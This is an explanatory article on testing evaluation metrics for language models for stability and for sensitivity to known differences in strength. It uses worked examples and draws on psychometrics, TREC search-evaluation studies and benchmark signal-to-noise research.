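# Checking whether an evaluation metric for language models is stable and separates stronger models from weaker ones

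## What the two checks are and what they can show

An evaluation metric for a language model is a procedure that turns the model's output into a number. Developers use these numbers to choose between models, track progress in training and report results to the public. The output is often open-ended, such as a report, a program or the result of an hour's work with software tools, and scoring it can take an elaborate procedure in which a second language model does the grading. Developers therefore often check the metric before they rely on it. Two checks are popular because they take little effort. The first repeats the measurement to see how much the score changes. The second scores models already thought to differ in strength to see whether their scores differ too. Psychologists ran both checks on tests for people long before language models, and most of the vocabulary and formulas come from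 them.

### One task, scored from 0 to 10

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools, receives a shop's sales records in which two monthly totals disagree. It has to find the mistake, correct the total and write a short report. That is one *task*, and each attempt at it is a *run*. A *rubric* lists the criteria and their weights: four points for the right cause, three for the right total, two for a record of the steps taken and one for clear writing. A *judge*, here another language model, scores the report using the rubric. The *metric* is all of this together, including the rule for averaging scores and any code that checks the total.

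The score measures a *system*, which is a model together with its prompt, tools and surrounding software. A better search tool can produce the same gap in scores as a better model, so a comparison of two models must keep everything else the same.

The *construct* is the ability the metric is supposed to measure, here something like skill at finding and fixing errors in business records. *Validity* is how well the scores support the conclusions people draw from them about that ability.

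### Repeating the measurement

*Stability* is how little a score changes when someone repeats or varies something that should not affect it. A claim of stability is meaningful only if it specifies what they repeated or varied.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Where the movement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | System, task, judge | Random choices as the model writes, tool errors, timeouts |
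| Tasks | System, judge | Tasks differ in difficulty, and each system has its own weak spots |
| Judge calls | The output and the judge | Random choices as the judge writes |
| Judges | The output and the rubric | Leniency, different readings of a criterion |
| Days | Everything the tester controls | Silent updates to a model behind an online service, changed websites |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, adds another source of variation, the wording of the prompt, which can change how models rank even when their random choices are switched off. The remedy depends on the source, since adding tasks does not reduce disagreement between judges. Few benchmark makers know which source makes their scores vary. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) reviewed the parts of a typical agent evaluation and judged that its makers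 sometimes quantify noise from scoring, rarely from ambiguous tasks, and never from the agent, its environment or the software that runs the test.

In *Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe MetricEval, an early framework for assessing metrics of generated text. They define "metric stability" as agreement between a metric's scores when it scores the same outputs twice, and "metric consistency" as agreement across the data points of a benchmark. They test validity separately. They tried the framework on 16 automatic metrics, using 1,700 news summaries written by 17 models. Most of the metrics were highly stable, as fixed formulas should be. Those that relied on a language model were less stable, and some fell below 0.9, the conventional threshold for good reliability. Xiao and colleagues recommend averaging several scores per output for these less stable metrics, and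 using a larger test set for inconsistent ones.

Whether high stability is a good sign depends on the theory of the thing being measured, as Cronbach and Meehl (1955) pointed out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the paper that set out the idea of construct validity. A measure of mood that never changed from week to week would be a poor one. Likewise, if a developer has improved an agent between Monday and Friday, an unchanged score on Friday may mean that the metric has missed the improvement.

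### Comparing groups known to differ

*Sensitivity* is how well the scores separate systems that differ in the ability of interest. The usual check compares the scores of two groups that ought to differ. Strokengine's *Known groups method*, an entry on a stroke-rehabilitation site, gives the example of a depression scale, on which people known to be depressed should score higher than people known not to be. With language models, the groups might be a large and a small model from one family, or this year's release and last year's.

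Cronbach and Meehl illustrated the logic with a scale of attitudes toward the church, which Thurstone and Chave had validated by showing that church members and people who did not attend scored differently. The scale was meant to measure attitudes rather than attendance, but its validity would have been in serious doubt if the two groups had scored alike. Cronbach and Meehl also expected only a coarse match between group and score. An intelligence-test question that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because it would measure little more than age.

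Failing the check is strong evidence against the metric, provided the groups really do differ. Passing it is much weaker evidence in the metric's favor, because two groups that differ in one respect usually differ in several, and the metric may be measuring any of them.

### The example on one task

Suppose five runs of a weaker model on the sales task score 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3, and five runs of a stronger model score 7, 6, 7, 7 and 6. Everything apart from the model is the same. The averages are 3.4 and 6.6, a gap of 3.2 points.

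The *standard error* puts a number on how far such a result would typically stray from its long-run value if someone did the whole thing again. For the average of $n$ independent runs it is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a single run from the average. For each model here the squared distances add up to 1.2, and dividing by $n-1=4$ gives $s^2 = 0.3$. The errors of the two averages combine to give the standard error of the gap:

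$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3}{5}+\frac{0.3}{5}} \approx 0.35.$$

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around the result, calculated by a method that would contain the long-run value in 95 of 100 repetitions. It extends a multiple of the standard error on either side of the estimate. With plentiful data the multiple is 1.96. With ten runs in two groups it is about 2.31, and the interval for the gap is 2.4 to 4.0. The 1.96 multiple relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points.

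The scores barely change between runs, and the gap is about nine times its standard error, so the metric seems to pass both checks.

### The same models on four tasks

Both models now do three more tasks, again with five runs each. The gaps on the four tasks, stronger minus weaker, are 3.2, 0.4, −0.6 and 1.0, with a mean of 1.0. The supposedly weaker model came out ahead on the third task.

Because both models did the same tasks, the right standard error is a paired one, which works on the gaps themselves. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, in which $d_i$ is the gap on task $i$ and $\bar d$ the mean gap:

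$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}{n-1}}.$$

The distances from the mean are 2.2, −0.6, −1.6 and 0, and their squares sum to 7.76. Dividing by 3 gives a variance of 2.59. Dividing that by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.80. With only four tasks, the multiple for a 95% interval rises to 3.18. The interval runs from −1.6 to 3.6, which includes zero, so the separation is no longer established.

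With this much scatter over four tasks, a gap would need to exceed about 2.6 points to be distinguishable from noise. That threshold is a simple version of the design's *minimum detectable difference*. With the same mean gap and scatter, the lower end of the interval would be just above zero if there were thirteen tasks.

The first calculation was correct, but it addressed only whether the stronger model does better on the sales task. If runs on the other three tasks vary as much as runs on the first, run-to-run noise alone gives the mean gap a standard error of only 0.17, so the stronger model's lead on these four tasks is secure. It might still not lead on other tasks of the kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks conflate different notions of performance and can misstate the uncertainty.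 The trade outlet Executive Gov describes two such notions, accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across a broader population of similar ones. Most people who read a leaderboard want to know the second, but a small standard error often applies to the first.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) shows how much intervals can narrow when repeated attempts at the same task are treated as independent. Each model attempted fifteen tasks five times under each of three conditions. The researchers drew fifteen tasks at random from the fifteen, with repeats allowed, and kept all five runs of each task they drew. They did this 10,000 times and calculated the interval from the spread of the results. These intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those that treated every attempt as independent, which the researchers declined to use.

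It is an easy mistake to make. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, for an accuracy $p$ over $n$ tasks with $T$ runs each, the standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(Tn)}$, which counts all $Tn$ attempts as independent. That is fine for one run per task. For several runs, a formula later in the same paper shows what is missing:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the measured average, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of one task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. If the between-task variance is five times the between-run variance, 400 attempts split into 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with forty runs each. In practice, standard errors often seem to be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language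 Models* (2026), which reviews this literature, reports that Messing (2026) found standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60% too small.

### Stability as a share of variance

A standard error is in the units of the score, which makes it hard to compare across metrics. The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is a share between 0 and 1:

$$ICC=\frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2+\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}.$$

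The numerator of the ICC is the variance between groups, and the denominator is that variance plus the variance between repetitions within a group. An ICC near 1 means that repetitions within a group vary little compared with the differences between groups. The interpretation depends on how the groups are defined, which differs between papers.

Mustahsan and colleagues compute the ICC for one system at a time, treating each task as a group. They ran 64 attempts per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tool use. On the hardest level, GPT-4o with web search got 6.6% right with an ICC of 0.304, so about 70% of the variance was luck between runs. GPT-5, a later model, got 44.2% right with an ICC of 0.629. They conclude that a gain in accuracy should be trusted only if the ICC also rises. This goes too far, because a system with a 90% chance of solving each task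 would have an ICC of zero, since its tasks do not differ. Its accuracy would still be easy to estimate and would be a real gain over a system at 50%.

For comparing systems, it makes more sense to treat each system as a group. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) does this separately for each task. It warns against pooling the raw scores of several tasks, because differences between easy and hard tasks would then count as differences between systems, and the pooled ICC would be higher than the ICC on any single task. An agent's run can also finish without a genuine attempt at the task, for instance because the agent launched the wrong program, so the paper separates whether a run made a real attempt from how well the real attempts scored.

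On the sales task, the ICC with the two models as groups is 0.94. The variance between the two averages is 5.12. Subtracting 0.06 for leftover run noise gives 5.06, and $5.06/(5.06+0.3)\approx0.94$. That looks excellent, but it isn't evidence about other tasks.

The *generalizability coefficient* repairs this by asking what share of the variance in average scores comes from real differences between systems, given the number of tasks, judges and runs. In the simplest case, with tasks as the only thing sampled, it is

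$$G=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{st}^2/n},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{st}^2$ covers the tendency of particular systems to do well on particular tasks, together with leftover noise. For the four tasks the error term $\sigma_{st}^2/n$ is 0.323. Two averages that lie 1.0 apart have a variance of 0.5, which leaves 0.177 for the systems, and $G$ is about 0.35. Two systems are far too few to estimate a variance among systems, so neither figure deserves any weight as an estimate. But the fall from 0.94 to 0.35, for the same pair of models and the same judge, comes entirely from asking about more than one task. Where several judges score the outputs, their disagreements add terms of their own.

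The share also depends on which systems are compared. If they are all close in ability, the same amount of noise makes up more of the total variance and the coefficient drops. The standard error of measurement converts the share back into points on the metric's scale. It is $\sigma_X\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\sigma_X$ is the spread of scores across systems and $\rho$ is the reliability, the general name for such a share. Xiao and colleagues calculated this error for METEOR, a metric that compares a text with a reference text. A spread of 0.38 and a reliability of 0.966 give an error of about 0.07, and they suggest that a difference between two models below 0.07 is of little interest. This threshold is lenient because a difference carries the error of both scores, about 0.10 here, so the gap would have to be near 0.19 to meet the usual 95% confidence level.

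### Two bad metrics that pass

Now apply two other metrics to the same ten reports on the sales task.

A metric can be perfectly stable and still have no sensitivity. Metric A, for example, gives every report a 5. Rerunning the agents, swapping the tasks or waiting a month doesn't change the score, so the metric is perfectly stable in the everyday sense and its standard error is zero. But it fails the comparison of known groups because the gap between them is also always zero. The ICC is undefined in this case because, with no variance of any kind, its formula becomes zero divided by zero. A developer who reports only how closely repeated scores agree would see a perfect result.

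Real metrics rarely give every model the same score, but a benchmark that has become too easy comes close. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median one.

Metric B counts the words in the report. Suppose the weaker model's reports have 400, 420, 390, 410 and 380 words, and the stronger model's have 900, 880, 910, 920 and 890. The gap is 500 words with a standard error of 10, so it is fifty times its standard error, compared with nine times for the rubric. The ICC is 0.998. The word count does better than the rubric on both checks, and if the stronger model writes longer reports on every task, adding tasks will make the word count look even better. But a report's length is not evidence that the agent found the error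 in the sales records. The word count separates these two models because the stronger one happens to write longer reports.

An experiment can expose this by asking the weaker model to write 900 words while leaving its work on the records unchanged. The word count doubles, but the repair is no better. Cronbach and Meehl described a similar way to test intelligence scales, which they took from Gulliksen. If coaching raises a pupil's score on the scale without improving school performance, that counts against the scale.

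Desai and colleagues found what may be a real case in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias for which developers often report only accuracy. One of its questions mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A biased model may name the man, but so may an unbiased one that reasons badly. Across models, rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. However, models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most things, and Desai and colleagues did not control for this, so part of the link with reasoning may be a link with overall ability. Either explanation is a problem for using BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias.

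### How far reliability limits validity

A classical result connects the two properties in one direction. Write an observed score as $X=T+E$, where $T$ is the system's long-run average score and $E$ is random error unrelated to $T$. The reliability $\rho$ is the share $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_X^2$. Let $Y$ be a criterion, some outside measure of the ability, such as expert ratings. If the error $E$ has nothing to do with $Y$ either, only $T$ can contribute to the correlation, and

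$$r_{XY}=r_{TY}\cdot\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X}=r_{TY}\sqrt{\rho}\;\le\;\sqrt{\rho}.$$

The last step holds because no correlation exceeds 1. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a measure with a reliability of 0.40. Its correlation with a criterion can be at most $\sqrt{0.40}\approx0.63$, even if the criterion is free of error. Expert ratings do contain error, so when they are the criterion, the maximum is the square root of the measure's reliability times the ratings' reliability. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.81, the maximum is 0.57.

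A developer who finds that a judge's scores correlate only 0.5 with expert ratings should therefore check the reliability of both the scores and the ratings before blaming the rubric. The bound also assumes that the random errors in the metric and the criterion are uncorrelated, a condition that is easy to break. If the same judge call helps produce both, its random errors enter both, and the observed correlation can rise above the bound without any gain in validity.

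The converse fails because $r_{TY}$ can still have any value, including zero, when a reliability of 1 raises the ceiling to 1. The traditional name for $T$, the "true score", obscures this, because $T$ is true only in the sense that repeated measurements would converge on it. For Metric B, $T$ is the average length of a model's reports. Lin compares this to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which repeatedly shows its maximum reading and gives little information about the water.

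Repeating a measurement averages out random error but not systematic error. A judge that favors whichever answer it reads first will do so every time, and a second judge may do the same, so even close agreement between them does not rule out this bias. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests swapping the order of the answers, since a judge with this bias will then change its verdict. Consistency is easier to study than validity, and Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that most research on language-model judges examines their consistency and leaves their validity relatively unexplored.

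Xiao and colleagues tested a version of G-Eval, which has GPT-4 score summaries, with instructions to rate coherence. Its scores correlated 0.65 with experts' ratings of coherence, but 0.75 with their ratings of fluency and 0.75 with their ratings of relevance. The experts themselves had trouble separating coherence from relevance, so part of the overlap may come from their ratings rather than the metric. Even so, a developer who used this metric to check whether a new model writes more coherent summaries could see a repeatable gain that came from smoother sentences.

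## How search-engine researchers counted a measure's reversed verdicts

Search-engine researchers found a way to run both checks in one experiment. *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2000) counted how often a metric reversed its ranking of two search methods when the queries changed. The field already had many metrics, which it usually calls measures, and some rules of thumb for using them. The results supported the rule that a good experiment needs at least 25 queries and preferably 50, but contradicted the rule that the common metrics are equally reliable.

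A search experiment starts with a collection of documents and a list of *topics*, each describing something a person might want to find. Human assessors mark which documents are relevant to each topic. A retrieval method returns a ranked list of documents for each topic, and the metric scores each list and averages the scores. In the terms used so far, the retrieval method is the system and each topic is a task.

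Two metrics matter most here. *Precision at k* is the share of the first $k$ documents that are relevant. *Average precision* takes the precision at each rank where a relevant document appears, and averages these values over all the known relevant documents, with a zero for any that the method missed. If $r_i$ is 1 when the document at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is the number of relevant documents, then

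$$P@k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad AP=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i} r_i\cdot P@i.$$

Suppose a topic has three relevant documents, and a method returns one at rank 1 and another at rank 4 but doesn't return the third. Precision at 5 is 0.4, and average precision is $(1+0.5+0)/3=0.5$. If the second document moves up to rank 2, average precision rises to 0.67 but precision at 5 stays at 0.4.

### Sixteen errors in 756 comparisons

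The data came from the 1999 round of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search methods on shared collections. *The TREC-8 Query Track* (Buckley and Walz, 1999) describes a joint effort by some of these groups to study how results vary with the query. The track had 21 query sets, each wording the same 50 topics differently. Running nine retrieval methods on all 21 sets produced 9,450 ranked lists. In *The Effect of Query Choice on Information Retrieval*, Liggett and Buckley found that a word or two in a query could make a large difference to performance.

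The procedure and the count below follow class slides on the paper by Gultekin, Golge and colleagues.

1. Choose a metric and a threshold, called the fuzziness value. Two methods whose average scores differ by less than the threshold count as tied.
2. Take one query set and average the metric over its 50 queries for each of the nine methods.
3. Compare every pair of methods and record which was better, or a tie.
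4. Repeat with the other query sets, adding the results to the same tally.
5. For each pair, treat the method that won more often as the better one. Every win for the other method is an error.

The error rate is the number of these minority verdicts divided by the number of comparisons, ties included:

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{\sum_{\text{pairs}}\min(n_{A>B},\,n_{B>A})}{\sum_{\text{pairs}}(n_{A>B}+n_{B>A}+n_{A=B})}.$$

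Nine methods form 36 pairs, and testing each pair on 21 query sets gives 756 comparisons. For average precision, 16 comparisons went against the majority, an error rate of 2.1%. Buckley and Voorhees report about twice that error rate for precision at 30 documents, which would be about 32 errors in 756 comparisons.

An "error" here is only a verdict that differs from the majority. Unlike the known-groups check, the count uses no outside evidence about which method is better, so a metric that ranked the worse method higher on all 21 query sets would have no errors. Defining errors by the majority also makes unreliable metrics look slightly better than they are. Replacing the metric with coin flips, with no ties, would give an error rate of about 41% rather than 50%, because the smaller side of 21 flips averages 8.65.

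The overall error rate can also be low when a few pairs are very uncertain. All 16 errors could come from two pairs that each split 13 to 8, with no reversals in the other 34. Someone comparing the methods in either of those two pairs would get the minority result on 8 of 21 query sets, even though the metric's published error rate was 2.1%.

The count covers only changes in wording, because all 21 sets asked about the same 50 topics. It doesn't show how many topics an experiment needs. Gultekin and colleagues note that error rates fall as topics are added. Buckley and Voorhees warn that researchers using precision at 10, a popular metric for web search, need either many more than 50 queries or a very large difference before concluding that one method is better.

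This warning assumes a fixed number of topics, but the expense comes from human labeling. Precision at 10 needs labels for only the first ten documents in each list. In 2005 Sanderson and Zobel calculated from nine years of TREC data that this took 11 to 14% of the labeling effort that average precision required. An experimenter could therefore cover many more topics with the same effort, which made precision at 10 more stable than average precision.

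### What a low error rate leaves out

The threshold in the first step strongly affects the result. Suppose we compare methods A and B on ten query sets, and A's lead in points is 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, −1 and −2. The *tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which the gap is below the threshold.

| Threshold | A better | B better | Tied | Error rate | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
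| 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 100% |

The scores are the same in every row. A wider threshold removes errors, but it also turns verdicts into ties, and in the last row the metric never separates the methods. The metric from the previous section that gives every report a 5 would also have an error rate of zero. Ties lower the rate because they cannot be errors but still count in the denominator. In the second row, one of the seven decided comparisons is an error, which is 14%, but the formula gives 10%.

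An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the tie rate. For average precision, the 740 comparisons that were not errors include both majority verdicts and ties, so the 2.1% error rate doesn't show how often the metric separated two methods. According to a rule of thumb in Gultekin and colleagues' slides, verdicts become nearly random at an error rate of about 25%, but this threshold also depends on the tie rate. Coin flips would give an error rate of 41% without ties, but only about 23% if two in five comparisons were tied.

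Buckley and Voorhees judged that average precision best balanced high stability with few ties. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability*, recount that recall and precision over the first 1,000 documents were slightly more stable than average precision. (Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a method finds.) But when Tetsuya Sakai later counted how many pairs of systems each metric could separate, precision at 1,000 came last. A likely reason is that it ignores order, so two methods that find the same documents get the same score even if one puts them first and the other puts them hundreds of places down. Later work on language-model benchmarks combines stability and the ability to separate systems in a single signal-to-noise ratio.

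Webber and colleagues call the quantity from 2000 the *swap rate* and define it as how often the order of two systems on one topic set is reversed on another. Read literally, this definition gives a larger number than the minority count. If 19 of 21 topic sets favor one system and 2 favor the other, the minority count gives 9.5%, but two different sets drawn at random disagree 18% of the time. Anyone comparing published rates has to check which calculation each one uses.

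### Counting significant differences

A threshold chosen by hand applies the same cutoff to every pair of systems, although a two-point lead may be reliable for one pair and noise for another. Sakai proposed replacing it with a significance test, which accounts for how much each pair's gap varies between topics. *Discriminative power* is the share of system pairs whose difference is statistically significant. The other pairs are undecided, so high discriminative power means roughly what a low tie rate does.

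Sakai (2007), in *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, applied the method to 15 systems, or 105 pairs, on each of two collections, one Chinese and one Japanese. The test is a bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by redrawing the data. For each pair, it subtracts the average gap between the two systems' scores from the gap on every topic, so that the systems are equally good on average. It then draws a set of topics from these adjusted data 1,000 times, with repeats allowed. The *p-value* is the share of draws that give a gap at least as large as the real one, measured in standard errors. If it falls below a chosen level, often 0.05, the test counts the pair as separated.

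Voorhees and Buckley's older method, published in 2002, splits the topics into two halves and checks whether two systems change order from one half to the other. Sakai (2007), in *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests*, called this method "somewhat ad hoc" but found that it generally agreed with the significance test. The significance test has the practical advantage of using all the topics at once.

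Testing each pair of systems separately can produce many false positives when there are many pairs. At the 0.05 level, about five of the 105 pairs among 15 equally good systems would look significant by chance. Sakai's *Discpower* toolkit therefore tests all pairs together, with a method that accounts for the number of comparisons. It can also plot the p-values of all the pairs as a curve, which gives more information than counting the pairs below one cutoff.

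Discriminative power also depends heavily on which systems are compared. If a metric finds no significant difference between any two of ten strong systems, its discriminative power is 0%. Adding ten very weak systems, which don't differ significantly from one another but all score significantly below every strong system, makes 100 of the 190 pairs significant and raises discriminative power to 53%. The metric is no better at separating the strong systems, which are the ones a developer usually has to choose between. Webber and colleagues acknowledge that weak systems inflate their figures in this way, but they kept those systems because they wanted only to compare metrics with one another. Some other researchers drop the worst quarter of systems.

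Their main data were 129 sets of results on 50 topics, which 40 research groups had submitted to TREC-8. These sets form 8,256 pairs. Precision at 10 separated 64.5% of the pairs and average precision over the first 1,000 documents separated 72.5%, a difference of about 660 pairs. Most of that advantage came from using more of the list rather than from a better formula. When every metric used the first 100 documents, the best separated 71.6% of pairs and the worst, recall, separated 67.6%. Cutting recall back to the first ten documents lowered it to 60.3%, a bigger drop than the gap between the best and worst metrics at depth 100. Someone who compares two metrics at different depths can therefore mistake the effect of depth for the effect of the formula.

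More relevance labels did not always raise discriminative power. Assessors cannot read a whole collection, so at TREC they read the top documents from each contributing system, and unread documents count as irrelevant. Webber and colleagues scored the first 20 documents of each list with nDCG, a metric that gives less credit to relevant documents further down the list. It separated 66.9% of pairs with labels for each contributing system's top 20 documents, and 67.5% with labels for only the top five. The difference is small and not significant by itself, but it recurred across many metrics and depths. A developer who chose the setting with the highest discriminative power would have chosen the one with fewer labels.

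### Whether either number reflects what users want

None of these researchers claimed that a measure with few reversals also reflects how satisfied users are. Buckley and Voorhees offered their error rates to help people design experiments that give a desired level of confidence. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees distinguishes between measuring user satisfaction and measuring the quality of rankings, and calls laboratory tests "necessarily an abstraction". She defends them because many techniques developed in the laboratory went on to improve search systems in real use.

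Webber and colleagues point out that a metric that ranked systems by name would be perfectly consistent and highly discriminative but would hardly detect better search. They also found a less artificial problem. When a metric looks further down the lists than the assessors did, similar systems raise one another's scores, because a document that one system ranks high enough to be labeled also counts for the others that found it. A system that finds unusual documents doesn't get this benefit. One system, in which a person had helped with the searching, ranked second when assessors labeled everything the metric counted, whether that was ten documents per list or 100. It fell to the middle of the ranking under TREC's standard practice of labeling to depth 100 and scoring to depth 1,000. Across all the systems, scoring beyond the labeled depth changed the order only a little, so a measure of overall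 agreement would barely reflect the problem. But the problem affected the best and most distinctive systems, the ones researchers most want to score correctly.

Sakai (2013), in *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, says that discriminative power does not show whether a metric measures what researchers want to measure. It is useful for ruling metrics out, since a metric that rarely finds a significant difference rarely gives a conclusive result. Sakai rejects one version of the objection, that a metric could reach 100% by always scoring Bing's results higher than Google's. Sakai calls this cheating, because a proper metric depends only on the system's output and the human labels, not the system's name. That requirement excludes the Bing example but does not solve the general problem, because a word count like Metric B in the previous section also depends only on the output.

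To check whether a metric is right, Sakai turns to a different test, in which people see two result lists side by side and choose the better one. The metric's *predictive power* is how often it agrees with them. However, the paid online workers who do the judging are not real users, and some need screening out. The test is also hard to apply to a list meant to serve several kinds of user at once, since no single person can judge it for all of them.

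## How benchmarks for models in training were ranked by separation and noise

Developers have to choose the text for training a large language model before they can see its effect on that model, because training the model separately on each candidate collection of text, or *corpus*, would cost too much. Instead, they train a small model on each corpus, score the small models on benchmarks, and train the large model on the corpus whose small model scored best. This works only if the corpora rank in the same order for large models as for small ones, and on some benchmarks they don't. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to tell, with little compute, which benchmarks suit this purpose. They combined stability and separation, which search-engine researchers had weighed against each other, into a single ratio.

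### Decision accuracy

Testing the method requires the large models as well. Heineman and colleagues took them from an earlier project, DataDecide, which had trained models of several sizes on each of 25 corpora. The "large" models here have about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by commercial standards. *Decision accuracy* is the share of corpus pairs that the small and large models put in the same order:

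$$\text{decision accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with }(u_a-u_b)(v_a-v_b)>0}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

Here $u_a$ and $v_a$ are the benchmark scores of the small and the large model trained on corpus $a$. The product is positive when the same corpus has the higher score at both model sizes. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so agreement on 240 of them gives a decision accuracy of 80%. Without ties, Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation between −1 and 1, equals twice the decision accuracy minus 1.

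If the order of the small models were unrelated to the order of the large ones, decision accuracy would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The spread is this wide because the 300 pairs come from only 25 corpora and are far from independent. A decision accuracy between roughly 36% and 64% is therefore compatible with no relation.

### Signal, noise and their ratio

*Signal* is the largest gap between any two models, divided by the mean score of all of them. *Noise* comes from the *checkpoints* of a single training run, which are copies of the model saved along the way. It is the standard deviation of the scores of the last few checkpoints, divided by their mean. With $x$ for the final scores of different models and $c_1,\dots,c_n$ for the last $n$ checkpoints of one model,

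$$\text{signal}=\frac{\max_{j,k}|x_j-x_k|}{\bar x},\qquad \text{noise}=\frac{1}{\bar c}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}{n-1}},\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}.$$

Suppose five models take two invented benchmarks.

| | Bunched and quiet | Spread out and noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores of five models | 49.0, 49.5, 50.0, 50.5, 51.0 | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 |
| Signal | 2/50 = 0.04 | 20/40 = 0.50 |
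| Last five checkpoints of the middle model | 49.9, 50.0, 50.1, 50.0, 50.0 | 36, 44, 40, 38, 42 |
| Noise | 0.071/50 = 0.0014 | 3.16/40 = 0.079 |
| Ratio | 28 | 6.3 |

The second benchmark ranks neighboring models less reliably than the first, although it spreads the models ten times as far apart in points and most people would pick it from a chart of final scores. Neighboring models on it are only 5 points apart, and a single model's score moves by about 3 points from one checkpoint to the next. If the noise is bell-shaped and equally large for every model, two neighbors would come out in the wrong order in about 13% of comparisons. This would almost never happen on the first benchmark, even though neighbors there are half a point apart.

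MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and CommonsenseQA had nearly the same signal at one model size, 0.054 and 0.056, but their noise was 0.004 and 0.010. Heineman and colleagues recalculated decision accuracy many times, each time using a randomly chosen checkpoint from each model's last five. MMLU's decision accuracy was higher than CommonsenseQA's and varied less.

A model's benchmark score varies between checkpoints, and it also changes if the model is trained again from a different random start or with the documents in a different order. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 extra models to measure these last two effects. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated closely with both ($R^2$ of 0.82 for the random start and 0.86 for the order of the documents), so they use checkpoint noise as a substitute that requires no additional training.

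Variation between checkpoints doesn't measure the noise from the choice of questions, because every checkpoint answers the same ones. It also doesn't measure how much one finished agent's results vary between attempts. A benchmark can have little noise of one kind and a lot of another. BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, has enough questions to keep its sampling error low, but its scores move a lot between checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later model from the same institute, explains that models tend to swing between giving the more common answer on BoolQ and the less common one. The Olmo 3 team dropped BoolQ from its tests.

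### How well the ratio predicted decisions

The full study covers 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. The abstract gives the number of models as 375, and the introduction gives it as 465. The list in the appendix adds up to 465, but it counts 30 checkpoints from each of four training runs as 120 models. The number of separately trained models is closer to 350.

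The ratio of signal to noise correlated with decision accuracy ($R=0.791$, $R^2=0.626$), accounting for about 63% of its variance between benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated with decision accuracy, which makes sense because, as the example above shows, either can mislead without the other.

The exact figure is probably somewhat too high, because Heineman and colleagues tried more than 20 measures of the spread of scores and kept the one that best predicted decision accuracy. In that comparison, the chosen measure had an $R^2$ of 0.569, which fell to 0.490 when they measured agreement between small and large models with Spearman's rank correlation instead. The choice among the simplest formulas matters little, though, because the standard deviation divided by the mean reached 0.566.

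The chosen formula also doesn't measure how evenly the scores are spread. Heineman and colleagues want scores that are spread both widely and evenly, but the largest gap depends on just two models. If one corpus is terrible and the other 24 are indistinguishable, the signal is large, but only the 24 pairs that include the terrible corpus have a reliable order. The other 276 pairs are ordered at random, so decision accuracy would be about 54%. Very weak systems inflate discriminative power in search experiments in the same way. The standard deviation, which uses every model, performed about as well as the largest gap, which suggests that such outliers did not drive the result for these 25 corpora.

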